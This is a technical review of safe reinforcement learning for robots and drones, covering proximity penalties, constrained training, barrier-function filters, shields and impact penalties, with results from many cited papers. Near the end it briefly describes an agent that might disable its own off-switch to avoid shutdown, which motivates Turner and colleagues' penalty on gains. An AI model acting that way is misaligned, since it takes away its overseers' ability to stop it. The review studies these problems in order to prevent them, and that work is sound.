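The arm needed the penalty even when it could observe the pillars, which it could not do in the earlier runs. In 20 further runs per version, Hao gave the policy each pillar's relative position, clearance and height. Without the two penalties, the arm still collided in 13.5 percent of episodes at the training size and in 83.1 percent with the thickest pillars. With the full reward, the collision rate never exceeded 1.2 percent. The extra information did not help much when the reward gave the arm little incentive to use it. Two other learning algorithms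 produced the same pattern, although with each of them two of the 20 runs with the full reward mostly failed to reach the goal.

### Whether a larger collision penalty would do

In this experiment the arm could pass through the simulated pillars, so a collision carried little penalty. The proximity penalty also applied in full inside a pillar and raised the total penalty for each step there from 0.2 to 1.7. Perhaps the arm kept its distance only because the penalty for contact had increased.

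Hao tested this by removing the proximity and height penalties and raising the collision penalty to 5 and then to 10, 25 and 50 times the original value. With a penalty of 5, the average clearance was 9.9 millimetres, practically the same as before. With a penalty of 10, it was 17.3 millimetres, but the runs varied widely, and only three of the ten kept more than 20 millimetres. With the thickest pillars, the safe success rate was at least 50 percent in one of the ten runs with a penalty of 5 and in two of the ten with a penalty of 10.

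The penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the training size from 6.5 to 1.0 percent. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a collision penalty produces only enough clearance for the errors that occur in training. A larger penalty might produce a dependable margin, and Hao does not rule this out. But it might also teach the arm not to approach the goal at all.

### What the margin cost

The arm's path was about 19 percent longer with the full reward, at 57 centimetres instead of 48. At the training size it never hit a pillar, but in 5.7 percent of episodes it ran out of time before reaching the goal. It failed more often at the far edge of the goal area, where it reached 84 percent of goals, compared with 98 percent elsewhere. Without the two penalties it reached 99 percent in both places. Hao did not establish what caused this difference.

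For comparison, Hao ran a classical planner that took the pillars' exact positions and sizes as input and steered by attraction to the goal and repulsion from the pillars. It never collided, reached 90 percent of the goals at every pillar size and kept about 49 millimetres of clearance even as the pillars grew, but its paths were more than twice as long as the learned ones. If a robot can measure its obstacles reliably, a trained buffer may not be the best option.

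The evidence comes from one author and one simulated task. The layout never changed, and because the arm cannot observe the pillars, it could not avoid them if they were moved. Letting the arm pass through pillars probably exaggerated the failures without the proximity penalty, since going through often earned more reward than going round. Hao allowed this because the version without the penalties collided every time in preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, so the comparison would have shown only a failure to learn.

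The clearances may also be slightly too large, because the simulator measured them only once per move. Without the two penalties, the arm covered its 48 centimetres in about ten moves, so the tip could have come closer to a pillar, or even clipped one, between measurements. This affects both versions and is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

### Drone racing

Drone racing is a harder test of the idea because the goal is speed. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated four-rotor drones to fly through a series of square gates. The main reward was for progress along the straight lines between the centres of successive gates. An optional safety term penalised the drone for being off-centre within a chosen distance of a gate.

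They trained policies on a track whose gates moved and turned at random, and tested each policy on 1,000 new arrangements. Without the safety term, the drone's average margin in successful crossings was 0.67 metres and it crashed on 2.5 percent of the tracks. With a safety term that started 2.5 metres from the gate, the margin rose to 0.95 metres and the crash rate fell to 0.8 percent. The lap time on the standard track rose from 8.32 to 8.42 seconds, about 1 percent.

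In a race, a tenth of a second may matter more than a crash on one track in sixty. The proximity term lets the designer make that trade-off, but only roughly. When Song and colleagues doubled the term's starting distance to 5 metres, the lap took another 0.06 seconds, the average margin did not widen further, and the crash rate fell only slightly, to 0.6 percent.

They also tried the term on tracks generated entirely at random, where it reduced crashes from 47 to 26 in 1,000. In both experiments they reported a single crash figure for each setting, without the spread between training runs that Hao gives. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its exact size is less certain.

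### Later drones and arms

Designers have since used several other forms of penalty. In *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly among obstacles. At each step, the drone lost 0.05 × e^(−d) of reward for each of the nearest obstacles, where d is the distance to that obstacle in metres. This penalty shrinks with distance but never reaches zero, so the designer doesn't set a cutoff distance and chooses only a weight and the number of obstacles to count.

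In a simulated forest, the drone crashed in 1.96 percent of flights without the proximity term and in none with it. On an easier course it never crashed either way. An earlier method, which Xiao and colleagues reimplemented, crashed in 90.2 percent of forest flights. The proximity term does not explain all of that improvement, because their own policy crashed in less than 2 percent of flights even without it. They also added a penalty for total flight time, partly because the proximity term slows the drone. Removing the time penalty lengthened the forest flight from 7.31 to 8.57 seconds.

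In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) gave robot arms a penalty that grows roughly as 1/d inside a margin, where d is the distance to the nearest surface, so it rises very steeply near contact. They took d from a distance field, a map of these distances across the workspace, and updated it as objects moved. A second reward encouraged path changes toward more clearance.

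Haque and colleagues tested their arm on two simulated tasks, pushing a moving cube past another moving cube and removing a bar from a conveyor belt. Without the two distance rewards, the arm collided in 12 percent of the cube trials and 7 percent of the bar trials. With them, the rates were 5 and 1 percent. Task completion also rose, from 79 to 89 percent with the cube and from 90 to 98 percent with the bar, so in this case extra caution did not reduce success. Clearance in the riskiest trials rose by less than a centimetre in both tasks. The researchers removed both distance rewards together, so the proximity penalty's separate effect is unknown. On a real arm, collisions in the bar task fell from three in ten trials to one in ten, but that is too few trials to draw a conclusion.

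Some designers reward clearance instead of penalising its absence. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, trained a racing drone that flies from camera images and reached 21 metres per second in real flights. The drone receives a reward each time it passes through a gate. The reward is largest at the exact centre and falls in a straight line to zero at the gate's edge:

30 × (1 − offset from the centre / effective size of the gate).

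For choosing a line through the gate, this is equivalent to a proximity penalty. The drone earns the reward only by passing through, so it gains nothing by hovering near the centre.

Verraest and colleagues did not penalize hitting a gate. They found that such penalties hindered learning and brought no benefit, because a collision already ended the episode and with it all future reward. This finding about collision penalties is not evidence against reward terms based on proximity to obstacles. They used one themselves, a reward for flying through the centre of the gate.

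### Discomfort distance

Designers of robots that move among people often penalise them for coming within a "discomfort distance" of a person. Martinez-Baselga, Riazuelo and Montano (2024), in *RUMOR*, used a term of this type for a wheeled robot that crosses crowded spaces. When the distance d to the nearest obstacle is below 0.2 metres, the reward at each step changes by

−0.1 × |0.2 − d|.

The robot also gains 15 for arriving and 2.5 for each metre of progress, and loses 15 for a collision. In training, the obstacles were moving discs that did not react to the robot.

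Even at the point of contact, this penalty is only 0.02 per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used, a robot 40 steps from its goal loses about 0.1 in discounted arrival reward if it arrives one step later. A one-step detour would therefore be worthwhile only if it spared the robot at least five steps of almost touching someone. On these figures, the collision penalty probably does far more than the discomfort term to keep the robot away from people. The paper describes the discomfort term as a way to speed up training, which is consistent with its small size.

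The threshold is also low if the aim is comfort. A robot that passes a stranger at 25 centimetres receives no penalty, though most strangers would probably want more room. The simulation tests compared success, travel time, path length and speed, none of which measures how much room the robot gave people. Testing whether such a penalty changes passing distance would require training the same robot with and without it and measuring the distances, as Hao did with the pillars.

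### Margins, weights and forgotten hazards

The main objection to this approach is that the designer has to guess a margin and a weight for every penalty, and that each penalty covers only the hazard the designer thought of.

Hao checked how much the guesses matter by changing the margin or the weight of the proximity penalty and training ten policies for each setting.

| Margin | Weight | Clearance in training conditions | Path length | Collisions with 5.5 cm pillars |
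|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 1.5 | 25.3 mm | 52 cm | 42.2% |
| 6 cm | 1.5 | 36.8 mm | 53 cm | 12.6% |
| 8 cm | 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 58 cm | 5.8% |
| 10 cm | 1.5 | 56.5 mm | 60 cm | 9.2% |
| 8 cm | 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 52 cm | 42.8% |
| 8 cm | 3.0 | 67.8 mm | 76 cm | 1.4% |

With every setting, the arm kept more than twice as much clearance as without the penalty, and it did significantly better with the thickest pillars. A rough guess was therefore enough to produce some margin, though a particular margin was harder to produce. Halving either number left only about 25 millimetres of clearance. Doubling the weight nearly eliminated collisions, but three of the ten policies hardly ever reached the goal. The average clearance was always smaller than the margin in the formula, as expected from the argument about the two slopes.

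Supporters of the approach can reply that every reward involves such choices. Step costs and collision penalties also have weights, and leaving out the proximity term is the same as giving it a weight of zero. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the goal-only reward is neutral, but it is less help to a designer who needs a clearance of exactly five centimetres, because the clearance depends on the proximity term's weight relative to everything else in the reward. If someone later raises the step cost to make the robot faster, the clearance shrinks even though the proximity term hasn't changed. Constrained training, in which the designer sets a limit directly, is partly a response to this problem.

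The objection that the approach misses hazards is harder to answer. A distance field helps because it covers every surface on the map, so the designer need not list objects one by one. But the penalty applies only to the parts of the robot that the designer chose to measure. Hao's penalty covered only the tip of the arm, so the forearm could have swept through a pillar without penalty.

Designers also penalize behavior that never occurs. Hao expected that the arm might avoid the pillars by going over them, and added the height penalty to discourage this. No trained policy went over them, including those trained without the penalty.

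A penalty can also keep a robot from doing its task. One of Haque and colleagues' comparison methods learned to avoid collisions largely by staying away from the bar it was supposed to pick up. On the real arm, it removed the bar in none of its ten trials. They attribute this to the collision penalties outweighing the reward for handling the bar. A strong proximity penalty could have the same effect in any task that requires the robot to come close to something.

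Supporters can concede all this and still say that an incomplete list of penalties is better than none. If designers already know they care about clearance, it would be odd to leave it out because they haven't thought of everything else. That is usually right, but a wider path around one hazard may lead the robot into another. If a vase too low for the sensors stands half a metre from the pillar, a robot with a goal-only reward passes safely between the two, but a well-chosen proximity penalty makes it swing wider and knock the vase over.

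## The view that safety should be a limit

A designer who adds a penalty to the reward chooses its weight before training and learns only afterward how often the robot collides. Some researchers think the designer should instead specify how many collisions are acceptable, and training should find a weight that keeps the robot within that limit.

People often express safety requirements as limits. A speed limit or a maximum load must not be exceeded, and nobody can pay for permission to exceed it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) appeals to the same practice in engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm.

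When each collision carries a fixed penalty, an agent may still accept collisions if they bring enough reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose the car earns 20 per trip and can make two careful trips an hour or four reckless ones, and that one reckless trip in ten ends in a collision. Careful driving earns 40 an hour. Reckless driving earns 80 an hour minus, on average, 0.4 fines, so it pays better whenever the fine is below 100. If the pay per trip doubles, the fine has to double to deter reckless driving. Under a limit, the designer would choose an acceptable collision rate, and training would raise the fine until the car met it.

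Ray and colleagues objected to a fixed penalty for two reasons. A designer cannot tell before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent, and may end up with an agent that is dangerous or one that learns nothing. Even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not keep the agent safe while it is learning.

### Return and cost kept apart

The mathematical model for this approach is the constrained Markov decision process, for which the standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. At every step the agent receives a reward and, separately, a cost. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

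maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A designer can also define several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose a crossing has a cost of 1 if the robot hits the pillar and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the probability of a collision, and d = 0.001 allows one collision in a thousand crossings. In the earlier model with random steering errors, the shortest path that meets this limit clears the pillar by about 15 centimetres if the typical error is 5 centimetres, and by about 46 if it is 15. To get the same paths with a collision penalty, the designer would need a penalty of about 7 for the smaller errors and about 26 for the larger ones. If someone doubled the travel penalty, the designer would have to double the collision penalty too, but the limit would stay at 0.001.

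Treating safety as a limit addresses one complaint about proximity penalties, that their effect depends on everything else in the reward. The outcome still depends on training conditions, so a robot that later makes larger errors will exceed its limit.

### Finding the penalty during training

The usual way to train under a limit is the Lagrangian method, which multiplies the cost by an adjustable penalty λ, called the multiplier. Training repeats four steps:

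1. The agent completes a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The program estimates the average return and the average cost.
3. It adjusts the policy to increase return minus λ times cost.
4. It changes λ by a small multiple of the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit.

In symbols, the last step is λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where C is the average cost, d is the limit, and η sets the size of the adjustment. This raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit.

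The following three rounds use made-up numbers. The pillar robot loses 1 point of reward for each metre it travels and may collide in at most 2 percent of crossings, so d = 0.02. The multiplier starts at zero, η is 1, and each batch contains 100 crossings.

| Round | λ during the round | Average path | Collisions per crossing | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.21 m | 0.40 | 0.38 |
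| 2 | 0.38 | 10.21 m | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 10.22 m | 0.12 | 0.84 |

In round 1 there is no penalty for collisions, so the update only shortens the path. In round 2 each collision counts as much as 38 centimetres of travel, and the robot begins to keep farther from obstacles. By round 3 it collides less often, but its collision rate is still six times the limit, so the multiplier rises again.

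The multiplier keeps rising until the collision rate falls to 2 percent, by which point it may be higher than necessary. The robot then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the collision rate may rise above the limit again. A small η makes these swings milder but training slower. If the process settles, the final multiplier is an ordinary collision penalty, and in many cases a designer who knew its value could have used it from the start.

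The robot in the example also hit the pillar 90 times in three rounds. The limit applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, and the Lagrangian method does not enforce it during training.

Joshua Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) to keep the policy near the limit throughout training. It builds on trust region policy optimization, which restricts how far the policy can change in one update. Within that restriction, it searches for the update that most improves the estimated return while keeping the estimated cost under the limit. It therefore calculates a new penalty at every update, whereas the Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from the previous round.

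Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments, to compare such methods. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object in a cluttered space, and incurs a cost whenever it does something unsafe, such as running into the clutter. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode so that an agent cannot memorise a route. Besides the return and cost of the final policy, Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the average cost over all of training, which includes every collision during learning. Constrained Policy Optimization did worse than the simpler Lagrangian methods. This surprised them, because earlier results had suggested the opposite and Achiam was an author of both the Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym papers.

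### Household robots in simulation

Researchers have since applied the Lagrangian method to much larger systems. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Its tasks were to find objects, pick them up or do both in simulated homes.

They first needed situations in which the robot would do something unsafe. They drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 object models, and concentrated on five kinds of hazard:

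- narrow corners where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly
- obstacles that the robot has seen but that are no longer in view
- fragile things crowded around the object it has to pick up
- objects in precarious positions, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove, that it must not touch

Every unsafe event cost 1. If an event took several steps to unfold, the robot incurred the cost at the last of them.

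The baseline was FLaRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve only task success. Zhang and colleagues set their own robot's limit at 20 percent of the cost FLaRe had settled at.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per attempt, FLaRe | Cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
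| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total safety cost across the three tasks fell by 83.58 percent. Zhang and colleagues also report a 3.85 percent relative gain in task success, or about three percentage points. In a variant of FLaRe that subtracted the safety costs from the reward, the safety cost on the object-finding task fell only to 4.8 and success dropped to 75 percent.

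The results depended heavily on the training situations. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and success fell to 64.5 percent. Both results were worse than those of the variant with subtracted costs. A robot that rarely meets a hazard in training has little cost to reduce, whatever its limit.

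Zhang and colleagues set the limit at a fraction of the unsafe events another robot caused, not at a level anyone had chosen as acceptable. They did this to avoid picking an arbitrary number, and they note that it is common practice. But few householders would knowingly accept eight unsafe events every time a robot fetched something. The main argument for limits is that people can name the level they want, and this experiment did not test whether they can. Zhang and colleagues also ran the object-picking policy on a physical robot, but they describe its obstacle avoidance without giving numbers.

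*SafeDojo* (2026) replaces real collisions in training with simulated ones. A video model predicts what the camera would see if the robot arm carried out a proposed series of movements, and a second network estimates the probability of contact at each step. The arm learns from these predictions through a version of the Lagrangian method, with a limit of 0.2 on the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps in the series.

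On simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target, the arm finished the task without touching an obstacle in 53.25 percent of attempts, compared with 45 percent for an arm trained by SafeVLA's method. When the obstacles were in places not used in training, the two did about equally well, at 49.62 and 49.5 percent. A physical arm succeeded without contact in 70 percent of attempts across five tasks, though *SafeDojo* advises caution because there were few trials.

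*SafeDojo* also shows that designers sometimes still have to choose a weight when they use a self-adjusting multiplier. On one task, the rate of safe success was 38 percent when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2 and 26 percent at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier had little time to adjust from a bad starting value.

### What an average allows

All these limits apply to an expected cost, which is an average over many episodes. Suppose one robot scrapes a wall on every tenth trip, at a cost of 1. Another seriously injures someone once in 10,000 trips, at a cost of 1,000, and otherwise does no damage. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per trip, so both satisfy a limit of 0.1.

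Even without rare disasters, a low average cost can hide frequent violations. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tested SafeVLA's method on household navigation and counted an attempt as a success only if the robot arrived without a single violation. By that standard, 59 percent of attempts succeeded. The average cost of 1.82 was almost the same as in the original experiment, where 86.5 percent of attempts had succeeded by a standard that ignored violations. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

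Ray and colleagues mention that a designer can instead limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, or the average cost of the worst episodes, known as the conditional value at risk. In the example, the worst 1 percent of trips have an average cost of 1 for the robot that scrapes walls and 10 for the one that injures people, so a limit of 2 on that average would exclude the dangerous robot. Estimating that average would still require training data that includes some of the injuries. A stricter option is to set a separate limit for every state, as in a method by Gal Dalal and colleagues that corrects individual actions.

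Tayal and Nambi replaced the average with the worst moment. They define a safety margin ℓ(s) that is negative when state s violates a safety rule, and a value

V(s) = max over policies of min over times t of γᵗℓ(s_t).

A state's value is at least zero if some policy could avoid every future violation from there, and negative otherwise. During training, a network estimates whether the robot can stay safe after its next action. The update uses only the task reward if it can and only the safety estimate if it can't, so it never trades reward against safety in the same state.

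In five simulated environments, this method's success rate averaged 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Tayal and Nambi report that cost fell by 57 percent, but their table shows a drop of about 55 percent in the total, with individual reductions between 21 and 74 percent. They have not yet tested the method on physical robots, and they do not claim that it guarantees safety, because the safety value is a learned estimate.

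### Checking each action

A trained policy can still choose a bad action in an unfamiliar situation, so some designers add a safety filter, which checks every action just before the robot carries it out. One common type uses a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter permits an action only if

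dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts with a positive h therefore never reaches a negative one.

Take a trolley rolling straight towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most b metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Let h be the gap to the wall minus this stopping distance, in other words the distance it has to spare. If a is the trolley's acceleration, the inequality works out as

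a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With v = 1, b = 1 and α = 2, a trolley one metre from the wall has half a metre more than it needs to stop, and a must be zero or less, so the trolley may keep its speed but not increase it. If it is still moving at that speed 75 centimetres from the wall, it has to brake at half strength. At 50 centimetres it has to brake fully, which brings it to rest exactly at the wall. With a barrier function, the designer can set the clearance directly in metres, for example by subtracting another 0.2 from h to make the trolley stop 20 centimetres short.

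A filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, so it leaves safe actions unchanged. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. A second model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. The system locates that object with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper, and h measures the separation between the two. The correction itself takes about a third of a millisecond.

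In 1,600 simulated attempts at tabletop tasks in which the gripper could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 percent. Task success rose from 50.9 to 68.1 percent, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked things over and then could not reach its target. With rotation allowed, the share of attempts without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical arm in two tasks. They report that the arm avoided obstacles that it hit without the filter, but they give no success rates.

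Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. More than a fifth of the attempts still ended in a collision, and they traced most of these collisions to failures of those two assumptions. The system sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position, or discarded so many of the camera's measurements that the ellipsoid was too small. The filter also checked only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

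A filter can also make a robot worse at its task. When *SafeDojo* tested AEGIS with a different underlying policy, the rate of safe success fell from 39 to 28.5 percent. *SafeDojo* presents a competing method, but Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem themselves. After avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes in a position that was rare in the underlying model's training data, and it then moved erratically.

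Another kind of run-time check is a shield, which blocks actions that could lead to a violation of a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) use rules that specify which states the agent must never enter and which it must eventually reach. A program computes in advance the situations from which the agent can guarantee that it will follow the rule, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such situation. If the agent cannot observe its exact state, the shield accounts for every state the agent might be in.

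In the cliff-walking example, a shield would block any move into the cliff. The agent could explore at random along the edge without falling, and it would learn the short path there. Suppose, though, that a gust of wind can turn any move into a move down. Three gusts in a row could carry the agent from the top row into the cliff, so no crossing is certain to be safe, and a shield that requires certainty would block every crossing. If a gust strikes on one move in 40, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 64,000. A limit on expected cost could be set high enough to allow a crossing with that risk.

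A shield of this kind requires only a model of which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is. Its guarantee also covers the training period, which an ordinary Lagrangian limit does not. Carr and colleagues found that agents without a shield still made unsafe choices after training, and that shielded agents often learned faster because they spent no time on unsafe actions. But the guarantee holds only if the model includes every outcome that can occur. If the model left out the wind, for example, the shield would allow the agent to walk along the edge.

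### Clearance under a limit

None of these methods creates clearance unless the designer defines it as part of safety. If the cost counts only contact, a robot with perfect steering can meet any limit while almost touching the pillar, as it can under a collision penalty. A barrier function measured from the pillar's surface has the same problem. A critic named Cook points out in VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* that a self-driving car told to avoid collisions could still drive two centimetres from other cars all the time.

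The designer can instead count every step within half a metre of the pillar. A limit of zero keeps the robot out of that zone, but also prevents it from passing through a narrow doorway. With a limit of five steps, the robot can touch the surface for all five, because a step at one centimetre counts as much as a step at 49. An agent that maximises return will generally use all the steps it is allowed if doing so shortens the trip. To discourage the closest passes, each step has to count for more as clearance shrinks, so the designer still has to choose the shape of a proximity penalty, though no longer its weight.

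The evidence on whether a graded cost helps in practice is mixed. Tayal and Nambi had a model rate the danger in each camera image, using questions specific to each robot, and compared these ratings with a signal that registered only collisions. The questions for a small wheeled robot included how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room there was to manoeuvre. Those for a robot arm concerned its closeness to the obstacle and any overlap with it, and those for a household robot covered SafeVLA's five kinds of hazard. For the wheeled robot, the ratings raised the success rate from 31 to 54 percent, but also raised the average safety cost from 2.8 to 6.9. The arm showed the same pattern. In household navigation, the ratings did slightly better on both measures. When the household robot also had to fetch objects, they lowered the safety cost but reduced success from 60 to 49 percent.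 The collision-only signal did not simply leave the robots free to pass close to obstacles, since it often made them too cautious to finish. None of these figures measures how much clearance the robots kept.

Critics of constrained training also object that it only moves the original problem to the cost function, which someone still has to write. A designer who forgot the vase when writing the reward may forget it again. Ray and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that costs, like rewards, can be learned from people and may be easier to reuse. For example, a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help with another. They offered the claim about reuse as a conjecture, and it is more plausible for a rule about people than for one about clearance, since the right distance from a pillar depends on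 the robot, its speed and the room.

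## The view that impact in general should be penalised

Proximity penalties and limits on collisions both require a designer to specify what the agent must avoid, and no designer will think of everything. Some researchers therefore propose penalising the agent for any change it makes to its environment, so that it changes things only when the task reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

Penalising impact in general helps only if "disturb little" is easier to define than "do no harm". The Alignment Forum article *low impact* argues that it may be, because minimising side effects could have a much simpler core than avoiding bad ones. A designer could then write the penalty once and reuse it for every task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the approach also assumes people have already arranged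 their surroundings to suit themselves. Without that assumption, there would be no reason to expect a large accidental change to make things worse.

### Planners that leave things alone

Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave an early version of the idea in *The First Law of Robotics*. They imagined a robot that is told to fill a pothole and does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also imagined a program that is told to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

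Their agent was a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to make a goal true. They gave it two kinds of background instruction. If a condition C is true at the start, dont-disturb(C) requires it to stay true after every action. The weaker restore(C) requires only that C is true again at the end. The agent must obey dont-disturb even if that means giving up its goal, but it can leave a restore instruction unmet if the goal can't be achieved otherwise. It may therefore refuse an order that would destroy files, but not one that would only leave a drawer open.

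Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks each effect of the action against each dont-disturb condition. Suppose it could free space by deleting a paper, but has been instructed never to delete files without a copy on tape. It can copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free the space.

Weld and Etzioni's language could forbid any change to a given property, but someone still had to name the property. They also assumed that the agent knew everything about its surroundings and was the only cause of change in them. A strict ban also does not suit tasks that have to use something up. An omelette requires broken eggs, and the question, they wrote, is "How many?" A penalty gives one possible answer, because the agent loses some reward for each egg it breaks.

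Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed such a price for very powerful systems. The system would maximise

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no amount of success could pay for an enormous impact.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures impact by comparing the world with one in which the system was never switched on. This is difficult because everything the system does moves some atoms, and the differences spread for ever. The paper therefore suggests describing the world by millions or billions of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. One version of the penalty, R, is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. A system that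 took over the world would presumably change some of them.

Because R is based on probabilities, the system incurs little penalty for accidents that nobody could foresee. In one example, it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter then swings a close election. The choice of breakfast barely changed either candidate's chances beforehand, so R stays small despite the large consequences.

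Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and nobody can compute such an R for the real world. Later researchers replaced the billions of facts with a measure of what the agent is still able to do, which they could calculate in small simulated worlds.

### Two measures of lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract an impact penalty from the reward at every step. The agent receives

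r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the two differ, and β is a weight.

An obvious choice for d is a measure of whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Let R(s; x) be the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach state x from state s. The unreachability of the baseline s′ is then 1 − R(s; s′). This measure reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases carries the same penalty as breaking one.

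Relative reachability takes the size of the damage into account. It averages the loss of reachability over every state x in the set S of all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The maximum with zero means that only losses count.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random. For each one the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the best return it could still get from that reward after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

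penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s),

where λ is a weight and scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). Dividing by it prevents the size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering.

The argument for using arbitrary goals is that an action that makes an agent less able to pursue one goal tends to make it less able to pursue others. A smashed machine cannot make any kind of widget, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals it does not have will therefore probably stay able to pursue the intended one once its designers notice their mistake and correct the reward.

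A small example shows how the measures differ. A robot is in a room of four by four squares with a box that it can push but not pull. Because the robot has to push from behind, a box against a wall can only slide along that wall, and a box in a corner can't be moved at all. The box can be on any of the 16 squares and the robot on any of the other 15, which gives 240 states. The box starts on one of the four middle squares, from which the robot can reach all 240 states.

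For attainable utility, let there be four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it, however late:

- the box is on its starting square
- the box is in the top left corner
- the box is in the bottom left corner
- the robot is at a door on the right-hand side

The table compares three outcomes with the starting position.

| Where the box ends up | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, share lost |
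|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another middle square | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the left wall | 60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| In the top left corner | 15 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

Pushing the box to another middle square incurs no penalty, because the robot can walk round and push it back. Unreachability penalises the wall and the corner equally, while the other two measures penalise the corner more.

The penalties in the last column depend on which goals are chosen. If all four had been places for the robot to stand on the right-hand side, pushing the box into the top left corner would have received no penalty. Relative reachability avoids the need to choose goals by counting every state, but it requires the reachability of every state from every other, which is 57,600 pairs even in this tiny room. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned function per goal.

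Both measures are usually discounted, so a state or goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach. Even a reversible push then incurs a small penalty.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. They were thinking of an agent that will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder improvements that people want.

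### Choosing the baseline

An impact penalty also needs a baseline to compare the world with, and a poor choice of baseline can introduce new bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues built small grid environments to demonstrate this.

In the first, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a loss. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt, even though this does not help it reach the goal sooner.

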